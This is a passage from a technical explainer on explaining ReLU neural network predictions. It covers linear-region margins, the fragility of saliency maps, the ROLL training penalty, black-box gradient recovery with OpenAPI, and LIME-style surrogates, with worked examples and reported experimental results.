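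The gradient may change only a little at a boundary. The jump from (1, 5) to (3, 3) at the border of h2 is large because the example network has only two hidden neurons. In a network with thousands of neurons, one neuron switching on or off may barely change the explanation. An explanation can therefore be stable even when the margin is small, although a small margin guarantees less.

### Possible regions and occupied regions

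A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N regions, and Montúfar and colleagues proved that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. But a network needs carefully chosen weights to have that many. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the example of a sawtooth function of one input with 2^n teeth, which a network of 3n + 4 neurons can compute. When they added a little random noise to the network's weights and biases, most of the linear pieces disappeared.

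Hanin and Rolnick proved that when a network's weights are random, as they are before training, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A neuron creates a boundary on the line wherever its pre-activation crosses zero, and with random weights it is unlikely to cross zero many times.

Training could change this, since the weights do not stay random. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, by counting regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count began very close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, without moving far from its starting value.

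In their second paper, they counted regions in flat two-dimensional slices, where theory predicts about N²/2 regions for a network with N hidden neurons, whatever the number of layers. For 96 neurons, the prediction is 4,608. They tried to raise the count by training the network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which extra regions should help, but it rose by only a small factor.

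Chu and colleagues counted the patterns that their training data used in the OpenBox experiments:

| Training data | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found, constrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 2 | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 784 | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 784 | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

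Chu and colleagues attribute the difference between the number of conceivable patterns and the number that occur to the correlation between a neuron's state and the states of neurons in earlier layers. For the points in the plane, most of the difference comes from having only two inputs. Twenty-two straight lines can divide a plane into at most 254 pieces, so even a single layer of 22 neurons would produce far fewer than four million patterns. The 266 patterns they found are about what one would expect.

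The clothing images fall into only a few regions for a different reason. They resemble one another, and the networks had only two classes to separate. The first layer alone creates more regions than the images occupy, since eight flat surfaces in a space of 784 dimensions normally produce all 2^8 = 256 combinations of sides.

The theory of average counts therefore offers little reassurance about image classifiers. For a network with N neurons and D inputs, where N is larger than D, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for the whole input space is N^D / D!. With 1,200 neurons and 784 inputs, this is more than 10^480, which exceeds the 2^1200 (about 10^361) conceivable activation patterns and is therefore too large to narrow down how many occur. The stability of an explanation depends on how far each actual input is from the edge of its linear region.

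### One image per region

Lee and colleagues measured the region margins in an ordinary MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 300 neurons, which classified 98% of the test images correctly. All 10,000 test images lay in different linear regions, and each had a different set of coefficients. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the median region margin was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091.

An image file usually stores 256 grey levels, so one level is about 0.004 on this scale. The median margin is less than a sixth of one level. The margin for a single pixel is larger, with a median of 0.0053, so for half of the images, changing one well-chosen pixel by less than one and a half grey levels could bring the image to a boundary.

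These numbers agree with Hanin and Rolnick's results. They proved that, with random weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, N. In their MNIST experiments, the average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, at both random points and real images. For 1,200 neurons this range is 0.0003 to 0.00125, which includes Lee and colleagues' median (assuming both used the same pixel scale). Larger networks should have even smaller margins.

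This weakens one of Chu and colleagues' main claims for OpenBox, that its explanations are consistent because all inputs in a region receive the same one. Such consistency was useful in their small networks, where neighbouring images often shared a region. In Lee and colleagues' network no two test images shared a region, so the claim remains true but doesn't apply to any pair of images in the test set. OpenBox's list of linear classifiers also no longer summarises the network, because nearly every new image would add an entry to it.

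Whether similar images in different linear regions receive similar explanations depends on how much the gradient changes between those regions. This change cannot be derived from the algebra, so it has to be measured experimentally.

### How much the gradient changes

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested how much an imperceptible change to an image can alter its explanation without altering the predicted class. They used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the convolutional classifier SqueezeNet. They compared three kinds of explanation: the absolute input gradient of the predicted class's logit, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

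As a baseline, they raised or lowered each pixel value at random by a fixed amount. They then designed stronger attacks within the same limit. Each attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most alters the explanation, and keeps the image whose explanation changed most while the network still assigned it the original class. One attack lowers the importance of the 1,000 pixels that initially ranked highest. Another moves the centre of the saliency map as far as possible, and a third moves importance into a chosen part of the picture.

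Piecewise linearity hinders this search because the gradient is constant inside a linear region, so its derivative is zero and gives no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues solved this by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. They tested the altered images on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked.

After random changes of 8 brightness levels out of 256, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 on average, for all three kinds of explanation. The designed attacks reduced the overlap much further. In one photograph, the attack moved the focus of the saliency map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. The attacks affected integrated gradients least.

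Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise reshuffled importance within small areas of the saliency maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. An exact list of important pixels would therefore change, even though a viewer might notice little difference in the map. The designed attacks are stronger evidence of fragility, but they show the worst case, which matters most if someone has a motive to manipulate the explanation.

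A change of this size is also much larger than a region margin. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 8 levels moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.88, more than 1,400 times the median margin that Lee and colleagues measured. The change is invisible because it is spread over many pixels, but its total effect on a neuron can be large. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the fragility to the number of input features, and they found that the smaller images of CIFAR-10, another standard collection, were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

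An image's prediction can be secure even when its explanation is fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues used a smooth version of their network to compare, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the class score fastest. They found that the two can be close to perpendicular.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency maps for the original and altered images each correctly measure the network's sensitivity at that image. The maps differ because the network itself behaves differently at two images that look the same. But people usually want to know how the network would respond to a change large enough to notice, and a gradient that holds only over an invisible distance cannot show this.

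### Training a network to have larger regions

If the network causes the instability, one remedy is to train it differently. Lee and colleagues propose a training penalty called ROLL ("robust local linearity"), which is meant to keep the gradient constant over a larger area, whether the gradient is large or small. The usual training against adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies) is meant to keep the output stable instead.

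The most direct approach is to reward the margin itself. For each training example, the network would minimise

prediction loss − λ · (minimum over hidden neurons of |z| / ‖g‖)

where λ sets the strength of the reward. This objective is hard to optimise. Only the neuron with the nearest border affects the reward, a different neuron can take its place from one moment to the next, and the ratio can grow without limit as ‖g‖ approaches zero.

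Lee and colleagues simplify it by rescaling the neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes neither the network's output nor the neuron's border. They can therefore rescale each neuron until |z| is at least 1 for every training example, provided that no example lies exactly on a border. The distance to the border, |z| / ‖g‖, is then at least 1/‖g‖, so a small gradient guarantees that the border is far away.

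This replaces the ratio with two separate goals, to keep ‖g‖ small and to keep |z| at 1 or more. ROLL turns both into penalties and averages them over the hidden neurons:

prediction loss + λ · average of [‖g‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)]

The number C sets how heavily the penalty counts neurons whose pre-activation is too close to zero. At (2, 1) in the example network, both pre-activations are at least 1 in absolute value and both gradients have a squared length of 2, so the average is 2. At (1.2, 1), the pre-activation of h2 is only 0.2, so its term rises to 2 + 0.8·C. The formula resembles that of a support vector machine, a classifier that places its border as far as possible from the training examples. ROLL applies this idea to every neuron's border without using class labels.

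The final formula no longer contains the margin, so whether it enlarges the regions can only be determined by measurement. Lee and colleagues first tried it on points in the plane. Rewarding the margin directly enlarged the regions around the training points, while the relaxed penalty enlarged them everywhere and also created a central region where the gradient is zero. The explanation is perfectly stable in that region, but the reader learns from it only that small changes to the input have no effect on the output.

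### Computing every neuron's gradient

The penalty needs the input gradient of every hidden neuron, and backpropagation computes these one neuron at a time. Lee and colleagues found a faster way that uses only forward passes:

1. Run the input through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. Build a linear copy of the network with the same weights and biases, in which each neuron always uses the piece recorded in step 1.
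3. Feed this copy an input of all zeros, and then, for each feature, an input with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere.
4. Subtract each neuron's value on the zero input from its value on the other inputs. The differences are the derivatives.

At (2, 1) both neurons are on, so the linear copy passes both sums through unchanged, even when they are negative. On the input (0, 0) the sums are −1 and 0. On (1, 0) they are 0 and 1, so both derivatives with respect to x1 are 1. On (0, 1) they are 0 and −1, so the derivatives with respect to x2 are 1 and −1. This recovers the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). A network with D inputs needs D + 1 such passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

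For large images even this takes too much memory. Since ‖g‖² is a sum over features, Lee and colleagues estimate it from a few randomly chosen features and scale the result up, which gives the right value on average. On MNIST, an ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds. The full penalty raised this to 312 milliseconds with backpropagation and 27 milliseconds with forward passes. Sampling three pixels reduced it to 3 milliseconds, with similar accuracy and margins.

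This form of ROLL suits neurons with ReLU-like activations. A max pooling neuron adds an inequality for each input it does not select, so Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling, which adds none.

### What the penalty achieved

On MNIST, Lee and colleagues compared the ordinary network with two networks trained with ROLL. They chose one to match the ordinary network's accuracy and allowed the other to be one percentage point less accurate.

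| Training | Test accuracy | Regions containing the 10,000 test images | Median margin | Largest margin | Median margin for a single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 0.0053 |
| ROLL | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 0.0530 |
| ROLL, stronger | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 0.1593 |

The median margin grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. The gain is large enough to be useful when only one pixel changes. In the more accurate ROLL network, any one pixel of the median image could change by 13 grey levels without affecting the explanation.

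The guarantee is still very small for changes to the whole image. Changing every pixel by one grey level moves an image by 0.11, which is more than the largest margin of any test image in that network. Nearly all the test images were also still alone in their regions. With the stronger penalty, more images shared a region, but some of those regions contained different digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7.

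Lee and colleagues also trained a recurrent network with 512 hidden neurons to identify which of nine speakers had pronounced a Japanese vowel. The penalty raised the median margin from 0.00006 to 0.0002 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.0012 with accuracy at 97%. They had no separate validation data and chose the penalty's settings on the test set, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

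The hardest test used Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, and an 18-layer residual network. Each image had about 270,000 inputs, so exact margins took too much computation. Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient of the correct class's logit could change when each pixel value moved by up to 8/256. They summed the absolute changes in all the derivatives and searched for the largest sum by repeatedly combining the images that changed the gradient most out of a large random set.

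Over 1,024 test images, the median worst-case change fell about 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047. The median of the average change under random alterations of the same size also fell about 6%, from 777 to 732. The value for the most extreme image fell more, from 5,474 to 3,883. Accuracy stayed at about 81%.

Smaller gradients may explain part of even this small improvement. The measure is an absolute difference, so it falls if all the derivatives shrink in proportion, even though the explanation is no more stable. ROLL penalises large gradients in the hidden neurons, which could shrink the derivatives in this way, and Lee and colleagues do not compare the changes with the size of the original gradients. Their example saliency maps do look steadier under ROLL, in both shape and intensity. But the large gains on MNIST come from a network with 1,200 hidden neurons, and the results on photographs provide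 little evidence that the penalty works as well at a larger scale.

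## Recovering the constant gradient from queries alone

The matrix product and the region margin both require the network's weights, which many users do not have. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls a model "doubly black-box" if its users can see neither its internals nor its training data. Its example is a building's energy management system, where several vendors supply the parts and even the owner may not know how the prediction model works.

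For a piecewise linear network, outputs alone are enough to recover the local linear model exactly, if the outputs are precise and all the queries fall in one linear region.

### One equation per query

Inside a linear region, a network with d input features computes

f(x) = a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + ad·xd + c

This formula has d + 1 unknowns, the d coefficients and the intercept, and each query gives one linear equation in them. So d + 1 queries determine all the unknowns if the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains them all.

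The example network has two features, so three queries are enough. Its outputs at (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1) are 4, 4.1 and 4.5. A step of 0.1 in x1 raises the output by 0.1, so a1 = 1. The same step in x2 raises it by 0.5, so a2 = 5. The intercept is then −3. Both coefficients and the intercept match the values computed from the weights. If the third query were at (2.2, 1) instead, all three points would lie on the line x2 = 1, and a2 would remain unknown.

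Forward finite differences estimate the gradient by stepping along one feature at a time. The estimate is exact on a linear piece for any step that stays inside the region, whereas on a curved function it is only approximate and improves as the step shrinks.

### When a query crosses a boundary

Larger steps can give the wrong gradient. At (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 3) the network returns 4, 5 and 12. Fitting an affine function to these values gives x1 + 4·x2 − 2, so the gradient appears to be (1, 4). The error comes from (2, 3), where h2 is off. Because the wrong formula reproduces all three outputs, we cannot detect the mistake from these queries alone.

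For a fourth query at (3, 2), the formula predicts 9 but the network returns 10, so the four points cannot all share one linear model.

The fourth query should be a random point, because some points would not reveal that the formula is wrong. At (4, 1), for example, the formula and the network both give 6, since the wrong formula agrees with the correct one wherever x2 = 1. A random point has zero probability of landing on that line.

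### OpenAPI

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) turned this check into an algorithm called OpenAPI. An API is the interface through which programs send inputs to a service and receive its outputs. OpenAPI looks for the same coefficients as OpenBox, which several of the same people worked on, but does so without the weights.

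Classification services usually return probabilities, which are not linear in the input. Their log-ratios are. If p_c and p_k are the probabilities of two classes, the softmax denominators cancel, and

ln(p_c / p_k) = z_c − z_k

where z_c and z_k are the logits. Inside a linear region this difference is an affine function of the input with d + 1 unknowns. The gradient of a single logit stays out of reach, because adding the same function to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

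To explain why an input belongs to class c, OpenAPI proceeds as follows:

1. Draw d + 1 points uniformly at random from a cube centred on the input, and query the model at each.
2. For each other class k, write d + 2 equations for the log-ratio of c and k, one for each random point and one for the input itself.
3. If every set of equations has a solution, average the recovered coefficients over the other classes and stop.
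4. Otherwise, halve the width of the cube and start again.

Cong and colleagues prove that if the d + 2 equations have a solution, it is the correct local model with probability 1. Their argument generalises the fourth query above. If any one of the random points is left out, the other d + 1 equations determine a single linear model. An omitted point that follows a different linear model can fit this one only if it lies on the flat surface where the two agree, and a random point has zero probability of lying there. They also prove that with only d + 1 equations, if even one sample follows a different local model, the solution is wrong for at least one pair of classes with probability 1.

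The proof assumes exact outputs and an input that does not lie on a boundary. Cong and colleagues say that OpenAPI may fail to return a valid answer at a boundary, so they cap the number of rounds at 100. OpenAPI could also return a misleading answer there. In the example network, the point (1, 1) lies on the boundary of h2. Once the cube is small, all three random points fall on the same side of that boundary in a quarter of the rounds. The equations are then consistent, and OpenAPI would report that side's gradient as if it were the only one.

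### Tests against the true coefficients

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with two piecewise linear models for each. One was a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 neurons, and the other was a logistic model tree, a decision tree with a linear classifier at each leaf. They read the true coefficients from the tree's leaves and computed the network's with OpenBox, which let them measure each method's error directly on 1,000 test images per dataset.

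The competing methods all queried at a fixed distance, which Cong and colleagues set to 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.00000001. One solved d + 1 equations without a check. ZOO used central finite differences, which step both forwards and backwards along each feature. Two versions of LIME fitted a linear model to the log-ratios, one by ordinary regression and one by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

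OpenAPI had the smallest error on all four models. No fixed distance suited every case. At a distance of 0.0001, ZOO's queries always stayed inside the region for the trees, but for the networks, at least one query left the region on 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits. At the smallest distance, the errors of the fixed-distance methods grew again for numerical reasons. Ridge regression failed badly at small distances. The outputs hardly varied there, so the penalty outweighed the benefit of fitting them and made the fitted model nearly constant.

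OpenAPI needed an average of 6.0 and 8.6 rounds for the trees, and 10.3 and 10.8 for the networks. It never needed 20.

In another test, Cong and colleagues altered up to 200 pixels per image, in the order each method ranked their importance. Following OpenAPI's rankings usually changed the predictions more than following those of three gradient methods that had access to the weights. This advantage probably comes from explaining differences between logits and from keeping the sign of each coefficient, which one of the competing methods discards. It cannot come from better information, since anyone with the weights can compute OpenAPI's coefficients by backpropagation.

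### Rounding and the choice of step

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a bound that explains why very small steps fail. If each output is wrong by at most ε, the forward difference estimate with step σ has an error of at most

√d·L·σ/2 + 2·√d·ε/σ

where L limits how fast the gradient can change. The first term is the error from curvature and the second is the error from imprecise outputs. Inside a linear region L is 0, so only the second term remains, and it shrinks as the step grows. The best step is therefore the largest one that stays in the region. With 784 features, outputs accurate to 0.00005 and a step of 0.001, the bound on the error is 2.8, more than half the length of the example's gradient.

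Log-ratios make rounding worse. If the example network's output is again the logit of a two-class classifier, the probability at (2, 1) is about 0.982, and converting it to a log-ratio multiplies a small error by about 57. The gradient recovered from three queries then depends on both the rounding and the step:

| Probabilities returned | Gradient with step 0.1 | Gradient with step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
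| Unrounded | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| To four decimals | (1.01, 5.00) | (0, 5.7) |
| To two decimals | (0, 7.0) | (0, 0) |

The last entry would also defeat OpenAPI's check. With two decimals, every query close enough to (2, 1) returns 0.98, so the equations are consistent and their solution is a gradient of zero. This is correct for the rounded service, which is constant there, but it gives the user no information about the network. Any implementation on a computer must tolerate small disagreements between the equations, so it also risks accepting samples from two regions whose coefficients are similar.

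Even unrounded probabilities have finite precision. Cong and colleagues found that the calculation became unstable when a probability was extremely close to 1, because nearby inputs received almost identical predictions. They also attribute the instability to the equations, which are hard to solve numerically when the queries lie close together. Replacing each query with its offset from the input, divided by the cube's width, would remove that second difficulty but would not restore digits lost from the outputs.

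Berahas and colleagues also extend their bound to arbitrary query directions. The error grows when some of the directions nearly coincide. Perpendicular directions, such as steps along the individual features, are best.

Central differences halve the part of the error that comes from imprecise outputs, but they need twice as many queries. They can also hide a boundary by averaging the slopes on its two sides. At (1, 1), stepping forwards and backwards by 0.1 gives (2, 4), the average of the gradients (1, 5) and (3, 3) on the two sides. Comparing the forward and backward slopes before averaging them would reveal the boundary.

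### The cost of many features

For an input with d features, OpenAPI makes d + 1 new queries per round. Explaining one 784-pixel image took roughly 8,000 to 8,500 queries to the networks on average. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 input features, so a single round would need more than 268,000 queries, and the matrix of the equations would have about 72 billion entries. Finite differences along the features don't require this matrix, but they still need about as many queries as a single round.

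Services that accept only ordinary image files are another obstacle. After nine halvings, OpenAPI's cube is no wider than one grey level, so it contains no image file other than the original. Cong and colleagues did not face this problem because they queried their own models, which accepted any real numbers.

The same linearity bears on the confidentiality of model weights, since every exact output is an equation that the hidden weights must satisfy.

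### If the service returns only a label

Labels can locate the border between two classes, even though they have no slope and so can't be used in the equations above. If positive outputs of the example network again mean class A and negative ones class B, the label changes between (2, 1) and (2, 0), and repeatedly halving that interval locates the change at (2, 0.2). A similar search finds another border point at (1, 0.4). The line through both points is x1 + 5·x2 = 3, so the gradient points in the direction (1, 5).

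The labels do not determine the gradient's length, because doubling the network's output would not change any of them. The method also requires the class border to pass through the region being explained. Otherwise, every query in the region returns the same label, so the gradient's direction is unknown too.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Exact recovery needs more queries than there are features. Statistical estimators have no such minimum. A common one draws N random directions u from a Gaussian distribution, measures the slope along each, and averages:

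estimate = average of [(f(x + σ·u) − f(x)) / σ]·u

In a linear region this estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, with σ = 0.1 and the directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −1) from the point (2, 1), the network returns 4.35 and 3.6, so the slopes are 3.5 and −4. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging gives (−0.25, 2.875). Solving the equations a1 + 0.5·a2 = 3.5 and a1 − a2 = −4 instead gives the exact gradient, (1, 5).

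A variance formula in *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019) implies that, for a linear function of d features, the typical error with N random directions is √((d + 1)/N) times the length of the gradient. With 784 features, an error of 10% takes about 78,500 random directions, while 785 exact queries in general position leave no error.

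Berahas and colleagues also compared the approaches on 69 standard test functions. With a step of 0.00001 and as many directions as features, solving the equations for perpendicular directions gave a typical relative error of about 0.25%. Averaging over Gaussian directions gave about 125%, and using eight times as many directions reduced this only to about 50%. The test functions were smooth functions rather than networks, but the larger error comes from the averaging and also occurs with linear functions.

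Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-Like Explanation under a Black-Box Setting*, use random queries to estimate integrated gradients instead of the gradient at the input. They argue that a gradient alone is a poor explanation, because it can be close to zero where a function has flattened out even though the feature produced the whole output. Each query in their method, GEEX, is a random point on the straight line from a reference input to the input being explained, plus Gaussian noise. As the number of queries grows, the sum of the estimated contributions approaches the difference in output between the two inputs. With noise of standard deviation 1.0 on MNIST, the queries spread far beyond any one linear region.

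GEEX used 5,000 queries per explanation, including on ImageNet photographs with 268,203 inputs. By the formula above, 5,000 Gaussian directions would estimate the gradient of a linear function of that many inputs with an error about seven times the gradient's length. Cai and Wunder reduce the noise on photographs by blurring the random changes, so that neighbouring pixels change together. They acknowledge that this makes the estimate somewhat less correct, because the estimator assumes that pixels change independently.

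The evaluation deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how much of the class score was lost on average, so higher is better. With deleted pixels replaced by those of the reference input, GEEX scored 0.947 on MNIST, compared with 0.943 for integrated gradients computed from the weights and 0.883 for a plain gradient estimated from queries. On ImageNet, GEEX scored 0.795 and integrated gradients 0.881. The estimated gradient scored 0.381, below the 0.400 for deleting pixels in random order.

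Poor estimation does not explain that last result. SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.378 in the same test. Deleting pixels changes the image a lot, so even an exact gradient may not predict the effect. When Cai and Wunder replaced the deleted pixels with random values, SmoothGrad scored 0.856 and the estimated gradient 0.729, so lacking access to the weights did matter in that version. They attribute GEEX's shortfall on ImageNet to the variance of its estimates, and GEEX's score moved towards that of integrated gradients as they increased the number of queries.

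## Fitting a linear surrogate over a neighbourhood

Exact recovery from queries works only if all queries fall in the same linear region, and in an ordinary image classifier that region may end within a fraction of a grey level. A local linear surrogate avoids this restriction by fitting one linear model to the outputs for queries from a neighbourhood that may contain many regions. Its coefficients can describe changes large enough to matter in practice, but they depend on the neighbourhood the user chose.

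### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain a prediction at an input x, LIME takes four steps:

1. Generate many altered copies of x.
2. Query the predictor at each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from x.
4. Fit a linear model with few nonzero coefficients to the weighted outputs, and report those coefficients.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, write the objective as the choice of a simple model g that minimises

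average over samples z of π(x, z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π is the weight and Ω is a penalty on complexity, such as the number of nonzero coefficients. A common weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to the sample and σ is the kernel width.

To generate samples from an image, LIME cuts it into segments and switches some of them off, for example by painting them a single colour. For tables of numbers, it draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever x lies (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*). In both cases only the weights make the explanation local, and they do little to make it local if no sample is close to x. On ImageNet photographs, *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) puts the typical distance between an image and its LIME samples at about 0.7 times the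 length of the image's vector of pixel values.

The on/off version measures something closer to contribution than to sensitivity, as the example network shows. Switching features of (2, 1) to zero gives only four samples, (2, 1), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0), for which the network returns 4, 0, −1 and 0. With equal weights, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 1.5 for the presence of x1 and 2.5 for the presence of x2. If samples near the input get much more weight, the coefficients approach 4 and 5, the contributions found earlier by setting one feature at a time to zero.

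### The fitted slope is an average gradient

Agarwal and colleagues study a simpler variant, C-LIME, which keeps the original features. It draws samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on x, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature, and fits an ordinary least-squares model with no weights or penalty. They prove that, with enough samples, the fitted slope equals the average input gradient over the same Gaussian neighbourhood.

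The proof is short when there is one feature. Let a be a sample around x. Least squares chooses the slope w and constant b that minimise the average of (f(a) − b − w·(a − x))², and setting the derivatives to zero gives

w = average of f(a)·(a − x) / σ²

The derivative of the Gaussian density at a is the density itself times −(a − x)/σ². The right-hand side is therefore minus the integral of f times the derivative of the density. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the density to f, which leaves the average of f′(a). This is Stein's lemma, and it holds for each feature when there are several. It applies to a ReLU network despite the kinks, because the output is continuous and the gradient exists almost everywhere.

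Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 to remove the speckle from saliency maps. It computes the same average directly, by backpropagation at many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. C-LIME and SmoothGrad therefore give the same explanation in the limit, although C-LIME needs only the network's outputs and SmoothGrad needs its weights.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this on a simulated dataset with two features, on bankruptcy records with 15 and on online shopping sessions with 11. The networks had small hidden layers with a smooth activation, so the identity does not depend on piecewise linearity. With a standard deviation of 1, the two explanations nearly coincided after about 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires. SmoothGrad converged faster because each of its samples supplies a derivative for every feature, while a C-LIME sample supplies a single output.

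### How wide the neighbourhood should be

In the example network, h1 contributes (3, 3) to the gradient wherever it is on and h2 contributes (−2, 2), so the average gradient is p1·(3, 3) + p2·(−2, 2), where p1 and p2 are the shares of samples at which h1 and h2 are on. The point (2, 1) is 1.41 from the border of h1 and 0.71 from the border of h2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, h1 is on at 99.8% of the samples and h2 at 92.1%, which gives a slope of (1.15, 4.84).

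| Standard deviation | Samples in the region of (2, 1) | Fitted slope | Surrogate's value at (2, 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically all | (1.00, 5.00) | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 92% | (1.15, 4.84) | 3.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 70% | (1.24, 4.28) | 3.75 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 49% | (1.00, 3.56) | 3.80 | 0.88 |

R² is the share of the variation in the predictor's outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

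A narrow fit returns the region's gradient. At a standard deviation of 2, the slope is a weighted average of the gradients (1, 5), (3, 3), (−2, 2) and (0, 0), with weights of about 49%, 28%, 15% and 9%, and no region of the network has that slope as its gradient. Its first coefficient matches the correct local value only by coincidence, because the region with coefficient 3 raises the average about as much as the other two lower it. As the width grows without limit, the share of samples in each region approaches a quarter and the slope approaches (0.5, 2.5).

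The wide slope can still be useful. Raising x2 from 1 to 3 raises the network's output by 8. The local gradient predicts a rise of 10 and the wide slope predicts 7.1, which is closer. For a rise in x2 of only 0.1, the gradient gives the exact change, 0.5, while the wide slope gives 0.36. The better width therefore depends on the size of the changes the reader has in mind, and an explanation that does not state its width is hard to interpret.

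A high R² doesn't guarantee that the surrogate matches the network at the explained input either. The widest fit in the table accounts for 88% of the variation, which many users would accept, but its coefficient for x2 is 29% below the local one. The surrogate also gives 3.80 at the explained input, (2, 1), where the network returns 4, because least squares matches the average output over the neighbourhood. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME does not enforce agreement at the explained input, and treats such agreement as a condition for an admissible explanation.

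On images, almost any practical neighbourhood width takes in samples from more than one linear region. If a neuron's border is at distance m, noise of standard deviation σ moves a share Φ(−m/σ) of the samples across the hyperplane containing that border, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share does not depend on the number of features. In the MNIST classifier whose median region margin was 0.0006, noise of 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels) would put 48% of the samples beyond the nearest border of a median image. Samples may also cross the borders of the network's other 1,199 hidden neurons.

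Wide neighbourhoods mix gradients from different regions, but they also make explanations steadier. The true gradient jumps from (1, 5) to (3, 3) at the border of h2, while the average gradient changes gradually as the input crosses it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the explanation changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, and that this constant is proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ. They give the factor as one half, which is slightly too small. For the function |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1 in size, the average gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at zero. The dependence on σ is still correct, so halving the width doubles how fast the explanation can change.

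### Why LIME fails when it is narrow

Narrowing the neighbourhood, as the table suggests for a user who wants the local gradient, can make LIME's own explanations uninformative. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on a dataset of wines. For one wine, reducing the kernel width from the default of 0.75 to 0.1 made every coefficient zero, and increasing it to 100 reordered the features.

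They trace the failure to the order of LIME's steps. LIME generates its samples without regard to the width and applies the weights afterwards. As the width shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on the explained input, and a single point cannot determine a slope.

LIME's default regression also has a ridge penalty, which caused the nearly constant fits that Cong and colleagues found at small distances. In the on/off example at (2, 1), a kernel width of 0.25 gives the samples (0, 1) and (2, 0) a weight of about one ten-millionth each. Without a penalty the coefficients would still be 4 and 5, but a ridge penalty of strength 1 reduces both to less than 0.000001. The penalty still shrinks the coefficients when the samples are drawn closer to the input as the width decreases. Agarwal and colleagues derive the slope of C-LIME with a ridge penalty λ. When every feature has the same variance σ²,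 this slope is the average gradient multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ). With σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the gradient (1, 5) shrinks to about (0.01, 0.05).

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, sets the neighbourhood's width through the sampling and weights all samples equally. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. For an image, it darkens each segment instead of removing it, multiplying the brightness by a random factor between 1 − σ and 1. If the predictor is differentiable at the input and the user sets no limit on the number of features, the surrogate's coefficients tend to the gradient as σ approaches zero.

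For an image, a narrow s-LIME explanation is the gradient with respect to the brightness of each segment. By the chain rule, this equals each pixel's value times the model output's derivative with respect to that pixel, summed over the segment. The explanation is therefore "gradient multiplied by the input", added up by segment.

The best average R² of each method, with the width chosen to maximise it, was as follows:

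| Data and predictor | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, convolutional network (AlexNet) | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST images, convolutional network (VGG16) | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FordA time series, residual network | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Diabetes records, network with a sigmoid layer | 0.97 | 0.72 |
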